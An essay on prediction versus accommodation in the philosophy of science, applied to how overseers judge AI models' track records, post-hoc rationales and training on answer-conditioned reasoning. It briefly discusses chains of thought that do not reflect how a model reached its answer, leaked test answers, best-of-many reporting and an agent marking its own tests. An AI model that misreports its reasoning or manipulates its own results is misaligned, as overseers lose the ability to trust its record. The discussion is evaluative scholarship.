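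The history is less clear, because Mendeleev's table also made sense of much familiar chemistry, and Douglas and Magnus think it uncertain which success persuaded people. Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* offers more direct evidence of what scientists believe today, from a survey of 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred successful predictions of unknown facts to the accommodation of known ones, but the social scientists did not. A survey can't show whether the preference is justified. Schindler also doubts that predicting coin tosses is much like testing theories, since a coin toss is unpredictable by nature and the phenomena that theories predict are not. An exam is a closer comparison for an AI system.

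### Ten questions

Suppose a reasoner answers ten questions, each with four options, and gets all ten right without help. Beforehand the overseer thought there was a 1% chance that it was reliable, which for the moment means always right, and a 99% chance that it picked at random. A random picker gets ten out of ten with probability 1/4¹⁰, about one in a million. The odds of reliability started at 1 to 99, and they rise to

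4¹⁰ / 99, or about 10,600 to 1.

Now suppose someone shows the reasoner the ten answers and asks for a rationale for each. All ten rationales arrive at the right option, but they would have done so whether or not the reasoner was reliable, so the probability that it is reliable stays at 1%. This assumes, as in Maher's example, that the decision to show the answers had nothing to do with the reasoner's ability. If a developer supplies answers only where a model has already failed, the probability that the model is reliable falls below the original 1%.

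An overseer learns nothing here from seeing that each rationale ends at the right option. The overseer could still learn something by checking the steps, since a random picker would probably struggle to write ten sound derivations even with the answers in view.

Small doubts about how the test was run can also remove most of the evidence that a perfect score seemed to provide. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the answers leaked, perhaps into the model's training data. A leak would produce a perfect score as surely as reliability would, and it was five times as likely before the score was known. Or suppose the developer ran the model a thousand times and reported only its best run. A model that picked answers at random would then have a thousand chances at a perfect score. The table shows how much difference this makes.

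| What the overseer knows | Probability that the reasoner is reliable | Chance that it gets a new question right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 1% | 26% |
| Ten right, answers shown | 1% | 26% |
| Ten right, 5% chance of a leak | 17% | 38% |
| Ten right, best of a thousand runs | 91% | 94% |
| Ten right, definitely unaided | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Howson describes an extreme case of the same kind, in which so many computers print different sequences that one is certain to match all 99 tosses. That computer's forecast of the 100th toss deserves no special trust, because there was never any chance that it had a method for predicting coin tosses.

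The modern definition of prediction leaves out timing, but it still matters when an answer became known, because the answer could have leaked to the reasoner. It is often hard to find out whether a scientist used a known fact to build a theory. Schindler argues that this makes a fact nobody yet knew better evidence, since the scientist can't have used it. Similarly, if a model answers a question about an event that hasn't happened yet, no one can have told it the result.

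The figure of 10,600 to 1 is also too high, because it assumes the reasoner is either perfect or guessing. Suppose the overseer still thinks it 1% likely that the reasoner is perfect, but 49% likely that it gets 70% of such questions right and 50% likely that it guesses. After ten correct answers, the reasoner is about 42% likely to be perfect and about 58% likely to be right 70% of the time. The chance that it answers the next question correctly has risen from 48% to 83%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher later showed that his result also holds when reliability comes in degrees.

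### Design and aim

The philosopher Roger White reaches a similar conclusion without using numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, when a theory fits the data, we need to explain why the theorist selected a theory that entails the data. The entailment itself is a matter of logic and has no cause. She may have designed the theory to entail the data, or she may have been reliably aiming at the truth, meaning that whatever led her to the theory gave her a good chance of finding a true one. Her success is evidence that her aim was reliable if she did not design the theory to fit, but not if she did, because the design already explains the success.

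White compares the theorist to an archer. An arrow in the bullseye is evidence of skill if the archer shot it from fifty metres away. If the archer pushed it in by hand, it is evidence of neither skill nor clumsiness. The ten supplied answers likewise leave the probability of reliability at 1%. Dellsén makes the related point that "a scientist built the hypothesis to fit the data" and "the hypothesis is correct" are not rival explanations, since both can be true.

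White calls his view strong predictivism. He thinks prediction would keep its advantage even for someone who had all the scientific community's evidence and background knowledge, because that person still could not be sure how reliable the community's instruments and ways of judging evidence are. The label is debatable, since on his account prediction still matters as a sign of something else. But he is right that knowing the arguments for a theory is different from knowing how reliable its source is. Similarly, an overseer could read everything a model has written and still need to check how often it is right.

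### Whether the timing matters

Keynes objected that all the credit belongs to the author's prior grounds and none to the timing. Maher can agree with him about pure guesses. In Maher's derivation, once we know that a method is random, the last toss is as likely to land heads for the predictor as for the reciter. But an onlooker usually doesn't know whether someone is guessing. Ninety-nine correct predictions make it overwhelmingly likely that the predictor had some grounds, even if nobody ever discovers what they were.

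In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes gives an example of when this matters. Someone with little financial expertise inherits a small fortune and has to choose between two advisers. Both can explain in detail why certain investments rose and fell over the past five years, but one gave the explanation before the five years began and the other gave it afterwards. A client who could judge the two explanations on their merits might follow Keynes and ignore the dates, but this client can't, and so should prefer the adviser who got the prices right in advance. Keynes's objection therefore counts against strong predictivism but not the weak form. He was writing long before anyone drew that distinction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what he would have thought of weak predictivism.

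Marc Lange objected with a version in which the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, and the predictor and the reciter both expect the 100th to continue the pattern. In this case we trust them about equally. Lange concludes that the original intuition depended on whether the 100 claims form what Nelson Goodman called an arbitrary conjunction, a set of statements in which establishing one lends no credibility to the others, and not on prediction itself. We can see the pattern in the alternating list for ourselves, whereas a random-looking list seems arbitrary until someone predicts 99 of the tosses and we suspect that something connects them.

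Maher's formula can account for this. When the pattern is obvious, anyone can call the last toss, so the ½ in the formula becomes a number close to 1 and P(R) hardly affects the result. Lange's example does show that we can have good reason to trust a prediction without any particular reason to trust the predictor. But the predictor's success can still be evidence about the predictor. If we had to bet on a different coin, we would want to ask the person who had called 99 alternating tosses before the first one landed.

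Nothing connects the answers to ten unrelated exam questions except the reasoner who gave them. That B is right for question 3, for example, has no bearing on question 4. A reasoner's record of answering unaided is most useful in cases like this. It is much less useful when the overseer can see why the next answer must be right, as with the sums of odd numbers.

John Worrall replied to both Maher and Lange in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013). He argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's view is best understood as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own. Worrall's criterion is whether scientists needed the evidence to fix the details of the theory, and he thinks this also gives the right analysis of Lange's example.

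*The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) discusses another good counterexample, from Worrall, in which a theorist correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row. This person clearly has a well-confirmed theory of seismic activity. It seems unnecessary to infer first that the theorist is reliable, and only then that the theory is sound. Syrjänen adds that nine successes would support the theory even if the theorist had reached it through some shaky assumptions.

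That seems right about earthquakes, because other people can use the theory to predict the tenth. A rationale for question 7 usually can't be used to answer question 11, so an overseer deciding whether to trust the next answer can rely only on what they know about the reasoner.

The same difference weakens two other objections that Syrjänen reports. Peter Lipton objected that scientists should evaluate theories rather than theorists, but evaluating the reasoner is part of an overseer's job. Howson and Allan Franklin thought that Maher stretched the notion of chance too far when he spoke of the chance that a theory is true given the attempt at theorising that produced it. That chance is hard to estimate for Mendeleev, who produced one periodic table. For a model that answers thousands of questions, the chance is roughly the share of similar questions that the model gets right.

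### The grounds for endorsing an answer

Maher and White focus on how a theorist arrived at a theory, but Barnes thinks the important thing is someone's reasons for endorsing it. On his account, a fact counts as predicted when someone gives the theory a high probability for reasons that don't include having observed that fact, regardless of how the theory first came to mind.

Barnes considers people who treat others' judgments as evidence. When a credible scientist strongly endorses an untested theory, a colleague has some reason to think the scientist has good background reasons for it. If the theory's predictions then come true, the success also supports those reasons. A scientist who endorses the theory only because it fits known results has not tested any background beliefs.

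This helps with a case that the ten questions left out, in which a reasoner sees the answer but doesn't rely on it. By Barnes's standard, Claude's answer for the square root of 0.64 belongs in the model's record because Claude didn't rely on the hint in the prompt, as it did for the cosine problem. An overseer who knew only that each prompt contained a hint couldn't have known which answer relied on it. The researchers found out by changing the hints.

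Barnes's critics think he relies too much on people who sound confident. The philosopher Glymour observes that scientists have constantly endorsed theories on what now looks like insufficient evidence. Leplin observes that endorsing a theory before anyone has tested it may simply discredit the endorser. Syrjänen, following Harker, argues that an endorsement's weight depends entirely on trust in the scientist's judgment. If a colleague has that trust, a strong endorsement should carry weight even when the scientist has accommodated the data, since the scientist presumably has other reasons for endorsing the theory.

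These are serious problems for Barnes's explanation of why prediction matters. They are also a reason to give little weight to a model's confidence until the overseer has seen how often its confident answers are right, since a model can sound just as sure of an answer it was given as of one it worked out itself.

### What belongs in the record

A track record of correct unaided answers supports trust in the reasoner, at least on similar questions. "Unaided" means only that nobody supplied the answer, so a model that recalls the right option at once and then composes a chain of thought leading to it still qualifies. If it does this ten times, the overseer should become as confident in its answers as if it had reasoned forward each time. The evidence that models often commit to an answer early is a reason to doubt that their chains of thought report what happened, but not a reason to discount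 their scores. Similarly, if the manager's last ten choices were all excellent, the director has good grounds for trusting the eleventh, whatever the director thinks of the pages the manager wrote the morning after.

However, the record is only as reliable as the marking. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage here, because a scientist who has already made a prediction may be tempted to manipulate the data so that it comes true, whereas one who builds a hypothesis around existing data can't have manipulated them to suit it. An AI agent that predicts that its program will work, and then reports the results of its own tests, is open to the same suspicion. An overseer can avoid the problem by settling the answers in advance, hiding them from the reasoner, and having someone else do the marking.

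A backward rationale adds nothing to a reasoner's record of reaching answers independently. If a model chooses option B and then, when asked, explains why B is right, it has given only one answer. Its explanations don't count as further successes, however many it gives, because each one had to end at B.

Whether a reasoner can reach answers independently doesn't determine whether a particular rationale is sound. The proof that consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a perfect square would be just as good if the person who found it had failed every exam. A model that has answered thousands of questions correctly can still write a bad argument for the next correct answer.

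## When the conclusion was used to choose the premises

Suppose a model reads a patient's hospital record and concludes that the patient has an infection. This kind of infection usually causes a fever, and the patient has none, so the model adds that a painkiller must have hidden it. Many painkillers do lower a fever, but the model found no painkiller in the record. It added one to its rationale to explain how the patient could have the infection without a fever.

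A good track record would be a reason to believe the diagnosis, but the reader couldn't tell from it whether the patient took a painkiller. To judge that, the reader needs to know what evidence there is for the painkiller and whether the diagnosis can be part of it. Philosophers of science faced much the same problem when they tried to define exactly what makes a fact a prediction.

### From new facts to unused facts

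Imre Lakatos and other earlier writers counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed instead that a fact was novel if it did not belong to the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was Mercury's orbit, which Zahar believed Einstein had not used to construct his theory.

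The philosopher Gardner pointed out in 1982 that this example illustrates a different condition. A physicist could set out to explain Mercury's orbit, build a theory entirely from other principles, and then find that the orbit follows from it. The orbit would be part of the problem, but the physicist would not have used it to build the theory. Gardner called this use-novelty.

The definition has the awkward consequence that the support for a theory depends on what the theorist was thinking. Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions "do not seem to relate to the epistemic standing of his theory". Syrjänen asks whether we should have less confidence in general relativity if astronomers had already observed the bending of starlight and Einstein had used their observations. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) quotes Alan Musgrave's version of this objection,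 in which two scientists reach the same theory by different routes. If only one of them used a piece of evidence, that evidence would support the theory less when she proposed it than when her colleague did.

The same complaint applies to rationales. Suppose one model reads in the medication record that the patient took paracetamol, then reasons from there to the conclusion that the patient has an infection. Another model starts with that conclusion and guesses that the patient took paracetamol. If both write the same note about the same patient, it seems odd to say that one note has better support than the other.

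Finding out whether a theorist used a fact they knew is also hard in practice, since they may have shaped the theory to fit it without realising. Gardner thought the best available test was whether the theorist knew the fact at all.

### Fixing a free parameter

Worrall answers the complaint by distinguishing between the core claim that a scientific theory usually has and the details that the core leaves open, which he calls free parameters. For example, the wave theory of light held that light consists of waves in a medium, but it did not give the wavelength of any particular light. Nineteenth-century physicists had to find the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light by experiment.

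The physicist shines the light through two narrow slits and sees a pattern of bright and dark fringes on a screen. According to the wave theory, the wavelength λ is

λ = dX / √(X² + D²),

where d is the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen, and X the distance from the central fringe to the next one. With slits 0.2 mm apart, a screen 2 m away and a fringe 5.9 mm from the centre, the wavelength comes out at about 590 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre.

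Apart from experimental error, this measurement is conclusive for anyone who already accepts the wave theory, but it gives no reason to accept that theory. If the fringe had appeared at 7 mm, the physicist would have calculated 700 nanometres. Worrall calls this support conditional, because the measurement supports the detailed theory only as far as there is independent support for its core.

Worrall compares the sodium experiment with the reasoning of a creationist who, following a suggestion by Gosse, says that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. The creationist uses each new fossil to fill in another detail of this theory, which then fits the fossil record perfectly. The logic and the kind of support are the same in both cases, but physicists had other evidence for the wave theory, whereas the fossils give nobody a reason to become a creationist.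 In a passage quoted in Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Worrall argues that any core idea can be made to fit the evidence, so if a fit were enough, evidence could never favour one core idea over another.

Once the evidence has fixed a core theory's parameters, further results can support the theory itself. After calculating a wavelength of 590 nanometres from the two-slit pattern, the physicist can work out what pattern the same light should make with one slit. The observed pattern could easily have been different, so a match supports the wave theory as well as the wavelength.

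The discovery of Neptune followed the same course. Uranus was departing from its calculated orbit, so Adams and Leverrier assumed that Newton's theory was right and worked backward to a planet that would explain the discrepancy. At that stage the planet had only conditional support, like the painkiller, but astronomers then saw it. Leverrier later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's motion with another unseen planet, close to the sun, but nobody ever found it.

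Evidence also supports a core theory when it follows from the theory with almost no adjustment. Seen from Earth, Mars occasionally stops and moves backward. To reproduce this, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to give Mars an extra circular motion and choose its size and speed to fit. If both planets go round the sun, the Earth periodically overtakes Mars, and Mars then appears to go backward. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries before Copernicus, but Worrall still counts it as a prediction, because Copernicus did not need it to fix any detail of his theory.

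Under Worrall's later criterion, unlike use-novelty, what matters is whether the evidence was needed to settle something the theory's core left open, not whether the theorist used it. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, apply the criterion to gallium, one of Mendeleev's missing elements. The chemist who found it knew nothing of Mendeleev's prediction and might have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published his first table. They think it would be bizarre to say that gallium would then have supported the table much less, since the table could be constructed without relying on gallium.

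The criterion also applies to Musgrave's two scientists. Suppose one physicist calculates 590 nanometres from the fringes and another guesses the same number by extraordinary luck. Worrall holds that the guess earns the wave theory no extra support, because the theory contains no reason to expect 590 rather than some other number and so needs the measurement no matter who states it. The simple definition, by contrast, would count the fringes as a prediction of the guesser's theory because she didn't use them. Conversely, if a physicist takes a number from the data without noticing that the theory already determines it, the data do support the core theory.

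Worrall roughly scores a theory by the number of results it predicts without having been fitted to them. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the two-slit pattern and use it to predict the one-slit pattern, or do the reverse. Either way, one result fixes the parameter and the other tests the theory, so the wave theory scores one. A theory that predicted both results without using either to fix a parameter would score two, and a theory that had to be fitted to both would score zero.

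The weak point is deciding what follows from a core theory without adjustment, because strictly speaking nothing follows from the core alone. Even Copernicus had to assume that Mars had no peculiar extra motion that cancelled the effect of Earth overtaking it. Worrall calls ordinary assumptions like this natural and the assumption of such an extra motion monstrous, which seems right, but he doesn't define "natural". He thinks unadjusted success supports a theory because it would otherwise be a kind of miracle, but he admits that this is not much of a justification.

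### The missing fever

In the model's diagnosis, the infection serves as the core theory, and the reason for the missing fever is the free parameter. If the patient has an infection, the missing fever suggests that a painkiller lowered their temperature, much as the distance between fringes gives the wavelength if light is a wave. The scheme suits rationales well because it separates what someone observed (the normal temperature) from what the model assumed (the infection).

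Suppose a patient had a 50% chance of infection before anyone took their temperature, and 20% of patients take a painkiller, whether or not they are infected. Infected patients have a fever 90% of the time without the painkiller and 20% of the time with it, and uninfected patients never have a fever. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| What the reader knows | Infection | Painkiller taken |
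|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% |
| No fever | 19% | 29% |
| No fever, and a laboratory test proves infection | 100% | 67% |
| No fever, and the chart shows a painkiller | 44% | 100% |
| No fever, and the chart shows no painkiller | 9% | 0% |

If a patient with no fever does have an infection, there is a 67% chance that they took a painkiller. This figure supports the model's premise only if the infection is assumed. Without a test for infection, the chance that they took a painkiller is only 29%, and the missing fever has lowered the probability of infection from 50% to 19%.

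A reader could easily make the same mistake here as the director who raised the probability of a premise because it explained the hiring decision so well. The reader may put the probability of a painkiller at 67% because a painkiller best explains an infection without a fever, and then use the painkiller to defend the diagnosis. That reader would put the probability of infection at about 33%, although no new evidence has raised it above 19%.

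The chart can break the circle because a nurse's entry about paracetamol doesn't depend on the diagnosis. If the chart shows the drug, the model no longer has to infer the premise from the infection, and the probability of infection rises back to 44%. This is still below the original 50% because confirming the painkiller largely removes an objection to the diagnosis but adds no evidence for it. The model would need something like a positive blood test for that. A model's summary of the chart also can't confirm the premise if it includes paracetamol because the model had already assumed the patient took it.

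The model that read about the paracetamol and the one that guessed it therefore deserve the same trust about the drug once the reader has opened the chart. Before then, how each model came to name the drug still matters, because knowing that the first model found it in the chart is a good reason to think the chart contains it.

### Whether fitted evidence counts at all

Some philosophers have claimed that evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Giere argued for this in 1984 on the ground that "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". If he was right, the missing fever could not support the painkiller hypothesis at all, even for a doctor who knew the patient had an infection.

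Howson (1990) disagreed in *Fitting your theory to the facts*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that a hypothesis has a fixed content and any particular fact either contradicts it or does not, so it makes no sense to ask what chance the fact had of refuting it. The experiment that produced the fact, however, could have come out differently and might then have contradicted the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, adds that guaranteeing a fit whatever the data are is different from guaranteeing a fit whether or not the hypothesis is true.

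Howson's example is an urn of black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back. If 620 of 1,000 draws are black, the ordinary statistical estimate is that 62% of the tickets are black, give or take about 3 percentage points. The estimate comes entirely from the draws, and the draws are excellent evidence for it.

The urn example shows that fitted evidence can count, but it is a special case because nobody doubts the background assumptions. Worrall observes that the draws support the estimate only if the proportion stays the same throughout, and that they give no reason to believe it does. We can ignore the possibility that a demon inside the urn is changing the tickets because we know how urns work, but we are not entitled to ignore the possibility that the patient has no infection.

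Giere's argument contains some truth about core theories. Whatever the fringe distance had been, a supporter of the wave theory would have found a wavelength to match, so fitting the wavelength could not have counted against the wave theory. But he was wrong to extend this to the detailed theory, because light with a wavelength of 700 nanometres would not have produced a fringe at 5.9 mm.

Howson also had an explanation of why prediction can look better than accommodation when it isn't. Take two theories, h and h′, that are equally probable to begin with. The evidence follows from h′ as it stands, but h has a free parameter, and someone has to set it to a particular value, a₀, to get the evidence out. The result, h(a₀), says everything that h says and something more, so it must be less probable than h:

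P(h(a₀)) < P(h) = P(h′).

Both h(a₀) and h′ entail the evidence, so learning the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The theory that predicted the evidence remains more probable only because it was more probable to begin with.

The diagnosis follows nearly the same pattern. Before anyone took the patient's temperature, there was a 10% chance that the patient had an infection and had taken a painkiller, and a 50% chance that the patient had no infection. Fever would be absent 80% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Once the reading shows no fever, the probabilities become 13% and 81%. The painkiller explanation remains unlikely mainly because it was less likely to begin with, and it would be just as unlikely if the model had generated it first.

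On this view, readers need no special rule against premises that someone chose to fit a conclusion. They can ask how likely the premise was beforehand and count any improbability against the whole account. This works when the premise is that a patient takes a certain drug, and a fifth of patients take it. It is much harder with a premise like "the referee is always sparing with praise", from the manager's page about the job applicant, because few readers could say how probable that was before the manager needed it.

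### Fitting the noise

Accommodation carries another risk when the evidence contains errors. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) gives the example of someone who records the length of a metal bar at different temperatures. Even if the true relation is a straight line, the measurements will lie slightly off it. A wavy curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass closer to every point than the line does, but it does so partly by following measurement error, which statisticians call overfitting, so it will do worse than the line on the next set of measurements.

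Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny proposes a theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie proposes a theory only after she has all the data. They ask whether we should expect Penny's theory to do better on future data.

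To answer it, they use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which corrects the fit of a curve for the number of adjustable parameters behind it:

score = log-likelihood − number of parameters.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve assigns to the data, and values closer to zero mean a closer fit. Each adjustable parameter gives the curve more freedom to fit errors in the data. Akaike showed that, under fairly general conditions, subtracting one from the log-likelihood for each parameter gives an unbiased estimate of how well the family of curves will predict new data.

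Suppose Penny proposes a straight line, which has two parameters, its slope and its height. Its log-likelihood is −52, and subtracting the two parameters gives a score of −54. Annie proposes a curve with nine parameters and a log-likelihood of −47. Her curve makes the existing data about 150 times more probable than Penny's line does, but its score is −56. The seven extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by only five, so the line will probably predict future data better, though a lead of two points is small.

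The score doesn't depend on who predicted what. If Annie had looked at all the data and proposed the straight line, it would still have scored −54. Hitchcock and Sober's main result is that once someone can score the theories directly, the history of their construction adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Penny and Annie propose the same theory. History helps when an onlooker can't see the theories or doesn't know how the scientists arrived at them. Penny's success is then evidence that she did not overfit, because a curve that followed the errors in the first part of the data would probably have missed the rest.

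Syrjänen argues that the benefit of accommodating more evidence can often outweigh this advantage. Annie had more data than Penny, and if both had chosen a straight line, Annie could have estimated its slope more accurately.

Annie could also cheat the score by taking her nine-parameter curve, already fitted to the data, and presenting it as a theory with no adjustable parameters. The log-likelihood would still be −47, but the parameter count would drop to zero, so the score would also be −47, easily beating the straight line. The formula allows this, even though the curve is just as likely to fail on new data as before.

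Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that scores of this kind are reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the data, for considering each candidate. If an established theory had given Annie all nine numbers before she took a measurement, a score of −47 would be fair and would count strongly in favour of the curve. The score is unfair when the numbers came from the data. Two identical curves with the same fit can therefore deserve different scores, so how they were produced seems to matter after all.

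The important question is whether there is an independent reason for the numbers, and other people can check that without knowing anyone's private thoughts. This is very close to Worrall's question of whether the evidence was needed to construct the theory. It also qualifies Hitchcock and Sober's result, because someone assessing a theory from the outside must first know which of its details came from the data.

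That qualification matters for rationales because a rationale presents its premises much as Annie's dishonest curve presents its numbers. "A painkiller hid the fever" looks as settled as the patient's age. Yet the model could equally have written that the infection was at an early stage or that the thermometer was faulty, and it would have written something different for a patient with a high temperature. Nobody can count the parameters in a page of prose, though researchers have begun to measure how much a reasoning text depends on the answer its author was given. Without a score, a reader who knows that a model chose a premise to fit its conclusion at least knows which sentence to check against the chart.

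### Are a model's correct outputs predictions?

People who work in machine learning call every output of a model a prediction. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) conclude that most of the successful outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction in the philosophers' sense.

They trained a small image-recognition network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using images of tissue patches from one Dutch hospital. On new slides from the same hospital, the network achieved an AUC of 0.98 out of a possible 1. It still achieved 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

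By the usual definition, all of these successes are predictions, since none of the test images were used in training. Pizzochero and Ratti reject this because training fits a model to patterns, not to single images. A new patch from the same hospital has the same patterns as the training patches, so they count a correct answer as an accommodation. A patch from the other hospital shares the signs of cancer but not the staining, so they count a correct answer as a mixture of accommodation and prediction.

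To say how much of each a given answer contains, they propose a *prediction score*. The network turns every image into a list of 512 numbers, which they treat as a point in space. The score is

S = (average distance to the k nearest training images) / √2.

A score of 0 means the network places the new image exactly where it places training images, and a score of 1 means the new image has nothing in common with them. For correct answers about the other hospital's patches, the median score was 0.11 with the 10 nearest training images and 0.19 with the 1,000 nearest. For mistakes, the median was higher, at 0.19 with the 10 nearest. Even among correct answers, the network's confidence fell steeply as the score rose.

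They found something similar in ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter model that fills in missing parts of proteins. They tested it on 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, about five years after its training data ended. Its 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17 with the 10 nearest proteins from a sample of the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti infer that models are least reliable at the kind of success that predictivists value most.

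The connection between distance and error is useful to an overseer, but the score is a doubtful measure of accommodation. Correct answers on unseen patches from the first hospital had a median score of 0.18 with the 1,000 nearest images, almost the same as the 0.19 for the other hospital. So the score barely separates the answers they call pure accommodations from those they call mixed. They take the closeness as further evidence of accommodation, but a network that had learned to ignore staining and respond only to cancer would also place the two hospitals' images close together, so better generalisation would look like more accommodation on this measure.

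Their broader definition raises a similar worry about science, since Einstein's prediction about starlight also relied on regularities in data he already had. They reply that general relativity rested partly on physical principles that did not come from those data, while the constraints on a network's training are generic and unrelated to cancer or proteins. This is a real difference, and it resembles Fatollahi and Alishahi's demand for a reason independent of the data.

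Pizzochero and Ratti think a model is supported by success on inputs that differ from its training data, and they don't conclude that models deserve little trust. Correct answers at the other hospital show that the network doesn't depend entirely on one laboratory's staining. More slides from the first hospital couldn't have shown this. A model's record of unaided answers is therefore more informative when the questions are unlike those it trained on. Outsiders often can't tell whether the questions are different, because the developers of many popular models don't publish the training data.

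All of this concerns outputs, not rationales. The network labels a patch as cancer without giving reasons, so nobody could have chosen premises to suit the label. A model that recognises an infection because it has learned from thousands of similar patients may be accommodating in Pizzochero and Ratti's sense and still be very likely to be right. Whether this patient took a painkiller is a separate question, and we still need to check the chart to answer it.

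## What models learn from reasoning written to a known answer

A doctor can check one invented painkiller against the chart. Developers have a harder job because they train new models on hundreds of thousands of rationales, many of them written from a known answer. But unlike historians of science, developers can test the effect of these rationales through training. A model that learns from them, usually called the *student*, must later answer new questions without seeing the answers. If backward rationales are worse lessons than forward reasoning, the student should score lower than one trained on forward reasoning.

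### Why developers start from the answer

Worked derivations are scarce, so Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed in *STaR* that a model write its own. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it attempt each question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

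The method stalls when the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore took each question the model got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as though the model had produced it unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the model scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on its own successful reasoning, and 72.5% when hinted reasoning was added. On grade-school word problems, the hints raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The hints also brought in harder questions that the model would otherwise never have trained on, so these gains don't show that backward rationales teach as well as forward reasoning.

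Checking for the right answer was a weak filter, since a guess passes one time in five. Some rationales that passed contained only the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it, without explaining why. Zelikman and colleagues warned that many more poor rationales would pass on yes-or-no questions.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

In many later projects, a large model is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, and a smaller model trains on that reasoning. Peng and colleagues call the practice reverse chain-of-thought generation. They worry that a model given the answer produces confident reasoning with no exploration, and that a smaller model trained to copy this style will fail when it doesn't have the answer. They devised three measures of how much a text depends on the answer.

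The simplest measure counts how many of the answer's content words appear in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question and giving rare words more weight.

A less visible kind of dependence shows in the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Let Q be the question, A the answer, and Rₜ the reasoning written before token t. Let H be the entropy of the model's prediction for token t, a standard measure of uncertainty. The measure is

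dependence = average over t of [H(given Q and Rₜ) − H(given Q, A and Rₜ)].

Suppose that without the answer, the model assigns equal probability to four possible next words, an entropy of 2 bits. With the answer, it assigns equal probability to only two, an entropy of 1 bit. The answer has removed 1 bit of uncertainty at that point. A text can score highly on this measure without containing any words from the answer.

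The remaining measure is recoverability, the share of a model's initial surprisal at the answer that disappears when the reasoning is added to its input. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because adding 36 and 59 step by step, with the carry, should make 95 completely predictable. Peng and colleagues accept this and treat only disproportionately high scores as suspicious, so the measure is more useful for comparing methods than for judging a single text.

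As a remedy, Peng and colleagues tried telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end, and also tried a more forceful version of that instruction. In another approach, the writer first makes an outline that lists each step by function, such as planning, inference or evaluation, with a short description that leaves out results. A step might say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the outline into full reasoning and can still see the answer while doing so.

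The first three columns of figures below show the measures on a scale where 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods. The last two show an 8-billion-parameter student model's scores after training. In ArenaHard, another model marks the answers to open-ended chatbot questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Writer's instructions | Shared words | Drop in uncertainty | Recoverability | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 |
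|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| Hide it, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 40.0 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared words but increased the hidden dependence. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, because a writer that must avoid the answer has to keep track of it. But on a larger model the dependence rose only slightly, from 49.6 to 50.8, and the researchers abandoned an earlier measure after a more careful rerun no longer clearly showed the increase. It is safer to conclude that the instruction conceals the dependence without reducing it. The outline lowered all three scores on both models.

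The benchmark results also need careful interpretation. The student scored 70.0% on AIME before training, and every method made it much worse. Peng and colleagues think the rationales taught it harmful habits, but the training questions came from ordinary chatbot use and included little competition mathematics, which might also explain the drop. They also trained the student on different texts from the ones they measured, and the training texts came from a much larger model.

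The researchers compared backward with forward reasoning on ArenaHard, using 16,000 training questions. Models trained on plain backward rationales scored 44.0%. Those trained on forward reasoning scored 45.2%, or 46.7% when trained on the best of three attempts, and those trained on outline-first rationales scored 48.2%. That last score rose to 55.1% when the researchers first trained the writer model to use outlines reliably, though the forward writer model had no comparable training.

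### What disappears when the writer can see the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, made a cleaner comparison in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 800 correct responses unaided and another 800 guided by a full solution. The researchers trained one copy of the same model on each set. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided responses 51.0%, and the copy trained on guided responses 20.2%. Since all the responses in both sets reached correct answers, some other feature of the guided responses must have caused the larger drop.

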